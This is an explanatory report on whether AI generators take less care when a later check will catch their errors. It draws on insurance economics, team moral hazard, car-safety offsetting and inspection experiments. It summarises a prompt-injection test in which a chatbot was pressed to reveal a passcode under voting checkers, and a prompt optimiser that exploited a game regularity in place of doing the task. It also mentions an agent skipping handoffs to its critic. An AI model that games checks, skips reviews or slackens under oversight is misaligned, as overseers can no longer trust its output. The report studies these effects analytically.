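# Moral hazard in AI oversight: does a generator take less care when a later check will catch its errors?

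## What is moral hazard between a generator and its checker?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of any loss. The term comes from insurance, where companies worried that people with a fire policy would do less to prevent fires. The same worry arises wherever one party produces work and another checks it before it is used. In many AI systems now, a language model writes a draft, a second model or a person checks it, and only drafts that pass go out. According to the moral hazard argument, these drafts will contain more mistakes than they would if nobody checked them.

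Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a small pipeline of this kind on a customer service chatbot. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, an administrative passcode and told it not to reveal the passcode to customers. Then they sent it a message meant to trick it into revealing the passcode. Six other model instances judged each reply, which went out only if enough of them approved it. Otherwise, the chatbot wrote a new reply and the vote began again.

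The chatbot here is the **generator**, the model or person that produces the work before any check. The six voters together are the **check**, a later step that can reject or correct the work. The chatbot wrote 1,137 drafts to get 1,000 approved replies. The voters rejected 137 drafts, one of them wrongly, and approved 32 that were unsafe. So 168 of the 1,137 drafts were bad, a **first-pass error rate** (p) of 14.8%. The check caught 136 of those 168, a **catch rate** (q) of 81%. The other 32 are **escaped errors**. They make up p(1 − q), or 2.8%, of all drafts, and 3.2% of the 1,000 approved replies that customers would have seen.

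First-pass quality and final quality can lie a long way apart. In a second task Watts and Sokol had GPT-4o-mini solve a maths problem and then pressed a plausible wrong answer on it. In a sample of 100 attempts, 62 ended with an incorrect answer. With six checkers in place, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, and the pipeline had to generate 2,405 answers to release 1,000. Someone who saw only the released answers could not tell how bad the drafts were, or whether they had been getting worse. (Neither task is a test for moral hazard. The generator received the same prompts with the checkers as without them, so it had nothing to react to.)

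In other pipelines a person does the checking. Tim Burdick, a family physician quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), does not foresee a patient portal that answers patients without a clinician editing the draft first. One of the researchers there worries that doctors will end up "playing AI janitor". The escaped-error rate does not include the time doctors spend fixing first-pass errors.

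### From fire insurance to hidden effort

The legal scholar Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, traced the phrase to the nineteenth-century fire insurance trade. The earliest use he found is in an American underwriting guide first published in 1862. By then, insurers distinguished physical hazards, such as a building's type of construction, from moral hazards, which came from the policyholder. Moral hazards included arson, fraud and what the trade called "interested carelessness", the carelessness of someone with a motive to let the place burn. In an 1867 guide, the insurer Aetna told agents to ask about an applicant's habits and debts, and never to write a contract under which the insured could make money from a loss.

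Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economics in the 1960s, and economists dropped the part about character. They use "moral hazard" to mean that insurance against a loss weakens the insured person's incentive to prevent the loss or keep it small. Mark Pauly wrote in 1968 that the problem has little to do with morality (quoted in The Incidental Economist). One can therefore ask whether a model's drafts get worse when a later check will follow, without first settling whether a model can be lazy.

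The economic concept also covers cases without insurance. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses the economist Bengt Holmström's account of teams, in which nobody can observe how hard each member works. Suppose some effort costs a member κ and adds ΔY to the team's output. The effort is worth making if ΔY > κ, but a member who receives only a share α of the output gains from it only if αΔY > κ. A self-interested member will therefore skip effort that would benefit the team when αΔY < κ < ΔY.

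Baker thought that economists overstated moral hazard. By his account, the evidence shows that insurance affects what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent one. For example, people with health insurance may go to the doctor more often without falling ill more often. He also pointed out that the standard model assumes that money fully compensates for the loss and that the insured person controls whether it happens. The argument about generators concerns prevention, where he found the smaller effect.

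Economists commonly prescribe checking as a remedy for moral hazard. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), which applies principal-agent theory to AI, lists verification of a model's output as a form of monitoring, alongside the management boards that watch over executives. Whether a check reduces moral hazard or causes it depends on what happens after the check finds an error. The check gives the generator a reason to take care if the error comes back as rework or a lost reward, but removes a reason if it fixes the error without any consequence for the generator.

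### The argument in steps

For a generator, the argument runs as follows.

1. Care lowers the first-pass error rate, and care costs the generator something, such as time or effort.
2. The check catches some of the errors, so fewer of them escape.
3. The generator's behaviour can respond to the check, either because the generator knows of it or because someone trained or selected the generator with the check in place.
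4. A caught error costs the generator less than an escaped one.
5. The same amount of care therefore saves the generator less than it would without the check.
6. The generator takes less care, and p rises.

The conclusion is only about p. Whether more errors escape depends on how p(1 − q) compares with the same generator's error rate when unchecked, so a good check can leave users better off even when the drafts get worse. The argument probably depends most on step 4, though that step looks harmless, because it rests on how much rework, blame or lost reward a caught error brings.

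*The Asymmetry of Attention*, a blog post by the programmer alm0stsurely, makes this argument about code review. It says that developers who generate code with a language model face few of the consequences of poor quality, because most of them fall on the reviewer. The post is opinion and has no data. Its one worked example partly contradicts the argument. The programmer submitted a change to an open-source project without properly understanding it, and a maintainer rejected it with a detailed list of faults. The programmer then adopted stricter personal rules for submitting code, so getting caught evidently had consequences for the developer too.

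*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, starts from the observation that AI tools reduce the effort of producing a patch without necessarily reducing the effort of reviewing it. The generator's side saves effort and the reviewer's side is left with the work of checking, as the moral hazard argument requires, but this does not yet show that anyone takes less care.

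An employee fits the six steps fairly easily. Careful work takes effort, the wage often stays the same either way, and a boss's anger over a mistake that reached a customer is worse than a colleague's note in the margin. A language model is a less obvious case because it earns no wage within a conversation, does no rework unless someone sends the draft back, and carries no blame into the next conversation. The operator pays for its tokens (the chunks of text that it reads and writes). For steps 1 and 4 to hold for the model itself, a prompt or a training process has to supply a substitute for the employee's incentives. Malenfant supplied one by writing payoffs into the prompt. Even then, some models helped a partner when the stated payoffs made this a losing choice, and misunderstanding the payoffs did not explain it.

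### Three routes to worse drafts

The most literal route is **choice**, in which a person or model takes less care because they know a check will follow. A model might be told in its instructions, for example, that an editor will correct the answer. Among people, this is hard to separate from social loafing, the habit of putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone.

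Anecdotes about a generator choosing to take less care often measure something else. *The Safety Net Paradox*, a post on thesythesis.ai, describes a system in which an AI agent was supposed to hand finished work to a critic. Someone added a trigger that called the critic automatically whenever the agent skipped the handoff, and the trigger accounted for 93% of reviews in the first day of proper logging. The post, presented as written by the agent, calls this moral hazard. But it gives no comparable figure from before the trigger, and skipped handoffs don't show that the agent's drafts got worse.

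Training can also make a model less careful, even if the developer doesn't intend it and the model doesn't know its work will be checked. Suppose a developer trains a model inside a pipeline that corrects its drafts, and computes the reward from the corrected text alone. A draft with a mistake that the correction step always fixes gets the same reward as a clean draft, so training doesn't favour the clean one. If the reward also penalises length, and the model needs extra text to check its own work, training will favour the careless draft.

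The remaining route runs through the **builder**, who sees that the check is catching the errors and settles for a cheaper or less tested generator. Here the model itself does not change; somebody picks a worse one. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, give the closest formal treatment. In their model a client pays an operator a share α of the value of the output. The operator secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens x to spend, and the client sees only the quality. Quality rises with tokens and levels off, as M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the model's ceiling and k sets how fast it gets there. With a price c per token, the operator maximises

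αM(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx,

and the best budget is x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk). Below a share of τ the operator spends nothing on that model. Above it, the client gets quality M(1 − τ/α). To take round numbers, if τ is 0.1, a share of 0.5 yields 80% of the model's ceiling and a share of 0.2 yields only 50%.

The choice between models follows the same logic. If the cheaper model has the lower τ, the operator uses it at small shares and switches to the stronger one only above some threshold, which may be unattainable. If the stronger model has the lower τ, the operator prefers it at any share worth working for. Sreenivas and Larson do not include a check in these equations, but a check that repairs errors should affect an operator much as a smaller share does, because it reduces the gain from a better generator without changing that generator's price.

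A higher p can be a deliberate choice rather than negligence. Watts and Sokol report that their pipeline's results depend much more on the checkers than on the generator, and they suggest that checking could let simpler models, small enough for a single PC, outperform more complex ones at particular tasks. A builder who follows that suggestion accepts a higher p, which becomes a problem if the builder has overestimated q.

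Field data tend not to separate these routes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub Copilot's AI code reviewer. Contributors at first submitted more pull requests (proposed code changes), and later fewer than in a control group. They handed more work to automated agents, and more requests failed. The contributors may have chosen to take less care, or switched to a generator that requires less effort. The study's explanation is that maintainers find it harder to judge what such contributions are worth. If so, the failure rate partly reflects how maintainers check the code.

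A check can also make first drafts worse even when no one is cutting back on effort. *The Validator Trap* (2026), an engineer's post on tianpan.co, argues that each new automatic check leads builders to add defensive instructions to the prompt, until the model does worse at the original task. The post offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would raise p through too much attention to the check.

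### What the effect is easily confused with

More errors can escape because the checker has become too trusting, even if the generator takes as much care as before. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* (Biro et al., 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts entirely unedited. The researchers had fixed the drafts in advance, so the generator's error rate could not change and the failure was entirely in the checking. Organisations can also become too trusting. A passage posted by the software blogger Willison (2025) describes them lowering their guard, or skipping human oversight entirely, because "it worked last time".

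Distrust has the opposite effect. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a causal theory from practitioners' writing, proposes that scepticism toward AI code makes reviews deeper and more effective, though slower. It also reports the complaint that polished AI code is harder to review. These propositions come from opinion, but they are reason enough not to assume that q stays constant when the generator changes.

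A generator can also learn to pass a flawed check. In Malenfant's game, an agent could pay to look up a hidden hazard for its partner, and the score depended partly on whether the team's final choices were right. An automatic prompt optimiser raised the success rate of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, from 22.2% to 100%, while its lookup rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimised prompt relied on a regularity in how the game placed its hazards. When Malenfant altered that regularity, the success rate dropped to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

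The two effects should differ in how many errors the check catches. Under moral hazard, the generator leaves more ordinary errors in its work, and the check catches more of them. A generator that has learned to pass the check makes errors that the check doesn't cover, so the check catches fewer and users encounter more. Some checks are harder to exploit this way. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), a system that writes mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, a separate Verifier compiles each proof and rejects any that contains a serious error or a placeholder for a missing step.

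*Ax-Prover* needs its Verifier partly because the component that writes the proofs sometimes stops early with errors remaining. Stopping early would be moral hazard only if the component did it more often with the Verifier than without it, so the behavior alone isn't enough to show moral hazard.

That comparison is hard to make fairly because adding a check also changes how many errors get recorded. Before a company adds one, it knows only about the errors that users notice and report. Afterwards it also has a log of everything the check caught, so the recorded error rate jumps even if the drafts are identical. Medical research has the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that studies that look carefully for side effects report more of them than studies that look less carefully. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* defines detection bias as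 a systematic difference between groups in how investigators determine outcomes, influenced by knowledge of who received which treatment. A company can address this in a pipeline by collecting drafts produced with and without the prospect of a check, before the check is applied to either set, and having someone who does not know which is which score them all by the same standard.

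## When does a check give the generator a reason to take less care?

Suppose a generator chooses how much effort, e, to put into an item before handing it over. More effort lowers the first-pass error rate, now written p(e). If an error escapes the check, the generator loses L, perhaps through an angry client or a lost contract. If the check catches the error, the generator loses C, which might be an hour of rework or a mark on its record. L and C cover only the generator's own losses, and users may lose far more.

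With a catch rate of q, the average first-pass error costs the generator

D = (1 − q)L + qC.

If effort costs 1 per unit, the generator picks the effort that minimises

e + p(e)D.

The check affects this choice only through D. The higher D is, the more the generator saves by making extra effort. The formula can also be written as D = L + q(C − L), which shows the effect of a better check more clearly. As q rises, D falls if C is less than L, rises if C is greater than L, and stays the same if they are equal. So a check weakens the generator's reason to take care only if C is less than L, which is step 4 of the moral hazard argument.

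That condition often holds, but it fails in some ordinary cases. Many escaped errors have no consequences for the person who made them. A wrong figure in a report may mislead a reader who never finds out, or surface a year later, when nobody can tell who typed it. L is an average over all escaped errors, including these, so it can be small even when the errors do great harm. If a reviewer finds the figure the same afternoon and sends it back, the error has worse consequences for its author than it would have had without the review.

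### A worked example

The calculation below is this report's own, and its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from any real pipeline. Let the error rate be p = 0.2·exp(−e), where e is the generator's effort. With no effort, the generator gets 20% of items wrong, and each unit of effort cuts the error rate by about 63%. Let L = 100. The generator adds effort until a little more would outweigh the loss it prevents. This happens when pD = 1, so the generator's best error rate is p = 1/D. If 1/D is more than 20%, the generator makes no effort and p stays at 20%.

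| Situation | D | Effort | First-pass errors | Escaped errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 100 | 3.00 | 1% | 1% |
| q = 0.8, C = 0 | 20 | 1.39 | 5% | 1% |
| q = 0.8, C = 10 | 28 | 1.72 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| q = 0.8, C = 100 | 100 | 3.00 | 1% | 0.2% |
| q = 0.8, C = 200 | 180 | 3.58 | 0.56% | 0.11% |

When the generator faces no penalty for a caught error, it takes so much less care that the check has no net benefit. The check removes 80% of errors, but the generator makes five times as many, so users still see a 1% error rate. A prediction based only on the original 1% error rate in drafts and the check's 80% catch rate would be 0.2%. This is correct only if C is 100, because only then does the generator take as much care as before.

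A small penalty for caught errors can substantially reduce the number that escape. The escaped-error rate in this example is 1/(L + Cq/(1 − q)), where C is the penalty for a caught error. With q = 0.8, the check catches four errors for every one it misses, so each unit of C adds four times as much to the denominator as a unit of L. Setting C to 25, a quarter of L, halves the escaped-error rate compared with C = 0.

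The exact cancellation at C = 0 comes from the shape of the error curve. If effort has a weaker effect, with p = 0.2/(1 + e), the same check raises first-pass errors from 4.5% to 10% and lowers escaped errors from 4.5% to 2%. Now suppose care is a single step, such as running a test suite, that takes 5 units of effort and removes every error. Without a check, the step reduces the generator's expected loss by 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the generator takes it and no errors escape. With the check, the step reduces expected loss by only 4, so the generator skips it and 4% of items go out with errors. Comparing C with L therefore shows whether care rises or falls, but the size of the change depends on how errors respond to effort, which has to be measured.

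### Overestimated checks and very good ones

The analysis so far assumes that the generator's estimate of q is correct. If the generator estimates that the check catches 90% of errors when it actually catches 80%, and C is 0, the generator acts as though D were 10 and lets its first-pass error rate rise to 10%. The check misses a fifth of those errors, so 2% of items end up with an uncaught error, twice as many as with no check.

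The mistake in the catch rate is small, but it puts the miss rate off by a factor of two, and the generator's level of care depends on the miss rate. At C = 0, reduced care already cancels the check's whole benefit, so any overestimate of the catch rate leaves users worse off than they would be without the check. Raising C to 10 does not quite prevent this, because the generator acts on a D of 19 and 1.05% of items escape. At C = 100 the error in belief has no effect, because the penalty is the same for caught and escaped errors and the generator's level of care no longer depends on q.

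At the other extreme, a check can be so good that lost care hardly matters. If q is 0.99 and C is 0, the generator makes no effort and p rises to its 20% cap, but errors get past the check in only 0.2% of items. In this example, p reaches the cap when q reaches 0.95. Above that, the generator can't take any less care, so users get the full benefit of each improvement in the check. In practice, the cap is the error rate of a generator that isn't trying, which could be much higher than 20% on a hard task.

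### When less care is efficient

A check can sometimes remove errors at a lower total cost than careful drafting. Suppose the generator's L of 100 is the whole loss from an escaped error, and that repairing a caught error costs 10, whoever pays. Without a check, each item costs 3.00 in effort and 1.00 in expected losses, about 4.0 in total. With the check and C = 0, effort falls to 1.39, escaped errors still cost 1.00 and repairs cost 0.40, for a total of 2.79 before the checker's fee. That total is about 30% lower, even though errors are five times as likely in the first draft.

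Setting C to 10 lowers the total slightly further, to 2.72. This is the lowest total any C gives here, because the generator now pays the true cost of each repair as well as of each escaped error. Higher values of C reduce escaped errors but waste effort. At C = 200 the total is 3.74, assuming the part of the 200 above the repair cost is a fine that somebody else collects.

The fee can overturn this result. At C = 0 the check saves 1.21 per item, so it is worth having only if the fee is less than that. Suppose the fee is 2. Each item then costs 4.79 with the check, against 4.0 without it. A manager reading the log would still see an apparent saving of 3.60 per item, because the check catches four errors per hundred items and each costs 10 to repair instead of 100 to let through. That figure overstates the benefit because most of those errors occur only because the generator takes less care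 when there is a check.

Efficiency also depends on whether the generator bears the full loss. Suppose an escaped error causes a total loss of 500, of which the generator bears only 100. The C that minimises total cost then rises from 10 to 110. The generator should therefore lose more from a caught error than from an escaped one, to make up for the harm it doesn't bear. Overestimating the catch rate also does much more harm. In the case above, where the generator believed q was 0.9, the total cost rises to 11.5 per item, compared with 8.0 without a check.

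### Teams in which nobody can trace the error

All of this assumes that someone can charge C to the right party. Holmström dropped that assumption in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which gives the theory of hidden effort behind Malenfant's game for language models. A generator and a checker are in the same position as Holmström's team members if their employer sees only the finished item.

Holmström's main result is that no way of dividing a team's output among its members leads all of them to work as hard as they should. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), give a careful proof. At the efficient level of effort, a member who slackens slightly saves about as much effort as the team loses in output. Suppose both are worth 1. Nobody knows who is responsible for the loss, so to deter everyone, each member's pay has to fall by at least 1. In a team of two, total pay would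 have to fall by at least 2. But the members share the whole output between them, so when output falls by 1, their total pay can fall only by 1. With n members, total pay would have to fall by at least n, so the shortfall grows with the size of the team.

The solution is to stop paying the whole output to the team. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each sum more than compensates the member for their effort, but the sums add up to less than the output, and someone outside the team keeps the rest. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains how this changes the case for having an owner. The economists Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist so that someone can monitor the workers. In Holmström's account, an owner is useful even without monitoring anyone, because the owner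 can keep money that the workers fail to earn.

This solution is fragile. In Border's version output depends on effort alone, so a shortfall proves that somebody slacked. A generator that makes random errors will sometimes miss the target while trying hard, and then everyone loses their pay even if nobody slacked. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the solution also does not work in general when members dislike risk. But risk aversion lets some contracts that do pay out the whole output succeed. One is what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low.

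For a pipeline, Holmström's theory points to a problem that the worked example left out by keeping L at 100 after the check was added. If the generator and checker instead split the blame for each escaped error, the generator's L falls to 50. With q = 0.8 and C = 0, D is then 10 and first-pass errors rise to 10%. Escaped errors are 2%, double the rate with no check, even though the generator has judged the check correctly. The checker also bears only half the loss, so q may not stay at 0.8.

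### Drivers and safety devices

The best-known real-world argument about people taking less care concerns car safety rules. In the mid to late 1960s the US government made seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels compulsory (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that without such devices annual road deaths would have been 20% higher. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. He estimated that the offsets were "virtually complete". Some car occupants survived who would otherwise have died, but more pedestrians were killed and there were more nonfatal accidents.

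Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, set out the theory behind this. A driver wants to arrive quickly and avoid injury. An airbag makes any given speed less dangerous, so the driver can keep to the same speed and be safer, or drive faster and give up some or all of the added safety. A driver may even speed up so much that the risk of injury rises. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether an airbag makes its owner safer, just as the answer in the worked example depends on the error curve.

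An airbag or seat belt lowers L, the cost to the driver of an accident that happens. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Peltzman makes the same point about regulation, arguing that it lowered the real cost of an accident and so encouraged risk-taking. Unlike a reviewer, who can make an author redo the work, these devices don't find errors and send them back, and they impose nothing like C. Evidence from driving is therefore most relevant to checks that repair errors without telling the generator.

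Pedestrians matter to the comparison because the devices did not protect them. A check that covers only some kinds of error can similarly shift harm to the kinds it misses. Suppose half of the errors in the worked example are factual slips, 80% of which the check catches, and half are reasoning faults, which it never catches. C is 0, and effort reduces both kinds equally. Without the check, 0.5% of items escape with each kind of error. With it, factual slips fall to 0.17% and reasoning faults rise to 0.83%, so the total stays at 1%.

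Researchers have disputed the size of Peltzman's effect ever since. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used data over time and found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

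There was also evidence against the claim about pedestrians. Leon Robertson had already challenged Peltzman's analysis in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), citing other research in which seat belts and federal standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) examined data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After controlling for vehicle type and age, he linked the standards to far fewer occupant deaths per mile travelled. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

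Winston and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy both devices, so a simple comparison of owners with non-owners would have overstated the devices' benefits. After allowing for this, they found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But only 16 accidents in the sample caused evident injury or worse. With so few, the study could easily have missed a real reduction of 20%, which is what engineers had predicted for injuries with early airbags. The study also didn't measure speed, so the faster trips are an inference.

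This dispute has lasted so long partly because the usual data can't settle it. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that crash tests measure what a belt does in a given collision but not how drivers respond to wearing one. Police reports omit every trip that ended safely. Aggregate data, such as state totals, avoid these biases but can answer only a limited set of questions. Maheshri and Winston are harsher about the field than many of its researchers would accept, but their point about crash tests seems right and applies directly to pipelines. Running a check over a fixed set of drafts is like a crash test, in that it measures q accurately but doesn't show how the generator will behave once the check is in place.

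### An overseer who sees only part of the work

Many checks don't find errors directly. A court reviewing a government regulation can see whether the agency held hearings and answered objections, but it may be unable to judge the science. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models such an overseer. The agency divides its effort between work that the overseer can observe and work that it can't, and both improve the regulation. The overseer can only block the regulation or approve it, and it approves if it expects the regulation to be better than the status quo.

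The catch rate is no longer fixed here. The overseer doesn't learn the regulation's quality before deciding, and has to infer it from visible effort. If the overseer vetoes the regulation, the agency loses it and all the work that went into it, so the agency never submits a regulation that it expects the overseer to block. In this model, oversight can change the agency's behaviour a great deal even when the overseer rejects nothing, so an empty rejection log is not evidence that a check is useless.

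If the overseer demands more visible effort than the agency would have chosen, the agency supplies it and cuts back on hidden effort, because each extra unit of effort is harder than the last and time spent on hearings makes more time on analysis less attractive. Total effort still rises and the regulation improves, or the overseer would not approve it, but the effort is poorly divided between visible and hidden work. As an invented example, let quality be 8√a + 8√b, where a is visible effort and b is hidden effort, and let the burden on the agency be (a + b)². Without the overseer, the agency chooses 1 unit of each and produces a quality of 16. If the overseer insists on 1.86 units of visible effort, hidden effort drops to 0.64 and quality rises to 17.3. The same total effort, split evenly, would have produced 17.9.

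A generator can therefore take less care over the parts of its work that the checker can't see while working harder overall. Someone who looked only at the hidden part would see what looks like moral hazard, even though the finished work had improved. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that the agency would be at least as well off if the overseer could see everything, because it could then win approval with a more sensible mix of effort. They conclude that training overseers or making disclosure easier is likely to help more than forcing agencies to disclose. This result depends on both the agency and the overseer wanting better regulation. A generator with no interest in quality might prefer to keep its work hidden.

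An overseer can also be too strict. If it demands too much, the agency gives up, and some regulations that both sides would have preferred to the status quo never get written. Where the agency's effort is a loss only to itself, because it would otherwise have wasted the time, society does best with an overseer who is more sceptical of regulation than society is, provided the agency doesn't give up. Where the effort is a real loss to society and society shares the overseer's view of the status quo, forcing the agency to work harder makes society worse off, because the regulation ends up only just good enough for approval, which doesn't make up for the extra effort. The same trade-off appeared in the worked example, where a C of 200 gave the fewest escaped errors but a higher total cost than a C of 10.

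### Checkers who relax too

The overseer in that model would like to threaten to reject anything short of excellent work. The threat isn't credible, because the overseer would rather approve a merely decent regulation than keep the status quo. Inspection games deal with a similar problem in the checker's own effort. A checker who expects clean work has little reason to make the effort of checking it. Unlike that model, these games don't assume that the check happens every time.

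In the earlier worked example with C = 200, the check makes the generator more careful. Suppose examining an item costs the checker 0.54 and catches 80% of errors, and the checker gains 90 for each error caught (the 100 saved, less 10 for the repair). Examining an item is then worthwhile only if p is above 0.75%. If the checker examined every item, the generator would lower p to 0.56%, and examining would no longer be worthwhile. If the checker examined nothing, p would rise back to 1% and examining would be worthwhile again. The two settle in between, with the checker examining about 42% of items at random and p at exactly 0.75%. Errors then escape in 0.5% of items, compared with 0.11% if the checker examined every item.

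Harsher penalties don't help in this situation. If C rises to 300, less checking is enough to keep the generator equally careful, so the checker examines only 21% of items. First-pass errors stay at 0.75%, because at that rate the checker is indifferent between checking and not checking, and escaped errors rise to 0.63%. Lowering the checking fee works better. A cut of one-fifth reduces first-pass errors to 0.6%. Another remedy is to take the decision away from the checker, for example by running an automatic check on every item.

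When C is 0, the opposite happens. More checking makes the generator less careful, which makes checking more worthwhile. With a fee of 2 per item, checking is worthwhile only if p is above 2.8%. Since p is 1% in a pipeline with no check and 5% in one that checks every item, nobody sees a reason to add a check to the first or remove it from the second. Both let errors through in 1% of items, but the pipeline with the check costs 0.79 more per item.

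## Do human inspectors slacken when a second inspector follows?

Airports, hospitals and factories often have two people inspect the same thing in turn. The first inspector is in the generator's position because they hand over work that probably contains some errors, and they know that someone else will inspect the same thing. The most serious error is usually missing something, such as a knife in a bag or a tumour on an X-ray.

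Two inspectors aren't fully independent, because each knows about the other and may count on them to catch faults. If inspectors did work independently and each found 70% of faults, two would find 91% between them and three would find 97.3%, according to a calculation in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024).

### Social loafing

*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016), a dissertation on the inspection of industrial components, traces research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group, to rope-pulling tests that Ringelmann reported in 1913. Pairs pulled 7% below their members' combined ability, groups of three 15% below and groups of eight 51% below. Pulling at different moments may explain some of that loss, but in 1974 Ingham and colleagues found that people also pulled less hard when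 they pulled alone while believing that others were pulling with them.

The usual explanation is that people make an effort when they expect it to bring them something they want. In a group, this requires a person's effort to improve their own performance, that performance to improve the group's result, and the group's result to benefit them. If nobody can tell who did what, the connection between effort and benefit is weak, and a person can expect neither credit nor blame. Making each person's work identifiable restores the connection. Bertović cites research from 1981 onwards in which people whose contributions were identifiable worked about as hard as they did alone.

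People also loaf more when their contribution duplicates someone else's, as it does in a double inspection, and when their partner is good at the task. If their partner is weak and they care about the result, they may work harder than they would alone, an effect known as social compensation.

A team score lowers both L and C for each inspector, because a miss counts equally against the team whoever made it. Care then also depends on whether the second inspector sees the first one's findings. In **blinded** checking they don't, so nobody connects a miss with the person responsible. In **nonblinded** checking they do, and a miss can embarrass the first inspector, which raises C. The first inspector should therefore take more care under nonblinded checking. The second inspector may take less, because after seeing a good colleague's findings they may expect little to be left to find.

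### Cymek's simulated mammograms

Cymek tested these predictions in two preregistered experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin. Participants searched grainy grey images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. The images were blurred except in a small window that moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image a participant searched and for how long. Four images appeared at a time. Their frame turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36 to prompt participants to hurry, but they could keep searching.

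Everyone saw the same 320 images in the same order. Only 32 contained a target, and there were 36 targets in all, nine in each block of 80 images. Some participants worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. The computers were not actually connected, and Cymek calculated the team scores afterwards by combining the records of people in the two positions.

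In the blinded experiment, Cymek told team members that their partner would not see their findings and that only the team's combined performance would be evaluated. These instructions should encourage loafing, and Cymek expected it from both first and second inspectors, but found none among the 60 people analyzed. First inspectors searched about as much of each image as people working alone, and search time did not differ significantly between the groups. First inspectors found 4.47 of the nine targets per block, while people working alone found 3.58, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.141).

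| | Alone | First | Second | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blinded: image area searched | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Blinded: targets found per block, of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Nonblinded: image area searched | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Nonblinded: targets found in last block, of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
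| Nonblinded: false marks in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

First inspectors in the blinded teams missed about 50% of targets, compared with 60% for people working alone. The second inspectors found 42% of what the first had missed, so both inspectors missed 29% of targets. Two people who each performed like the solo participants would both have missed about 36%. With the second inspection, however, teams placed 3.00 false marks over the whole session, compared with 1.60 for people working alone.

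The analysis of the nonblinded experiment included 57 people. Cymek told the first inspectors that their marks would go to a partner. The second inspectors saw marks on the images, but these came from a script. The script marked every target correctly in the first three blocks and none in the fourth, as if a reliable colleague had become tired or distracted.

First inspectors spent 8.89 seconds on each image, people working alone 7.62 and second inspectors 7.02. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. Most of that gap comes from first inspectors, who spent 1.27 seconds longer than people working alone, while second inspectors spent 0.60 seconds less, so the gap is not good evidence that second inspectors loafed. The longer search by first inspectors narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). People may take more care when a colleague will see their work, but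 the difference could also be due to chance.

Second inspectors found almost as many unmarked targets in the last block as people working alone, but they placed significantly fewer false marks than either of the other groups. They may have wanted stronger evidence before adding to the marks of a colleague who seemed excellent. They also agreed somewhat less than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.051), so any easing off was probably conscious.

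### Who relaxed in the earlier studies

The closest precedent is a pair of experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, which Cymek's later paper summarises. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing three tasks at once, including quality control. The first person did not relax under either blinded or nonblinded checking. The second person relaxed only under nonblinded checking, where they received the ratings of a highly reliable partner and cut back substantially on verifying them. They did not put the saved effort into the task that was theirs alone. Teams still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

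Cymek suggests that the second person was more likely to loaf in the chemical plant task than in the mammogram task because the workload was heavier. The experiments differed in other ways too, so they can't establish that workload was the cause.

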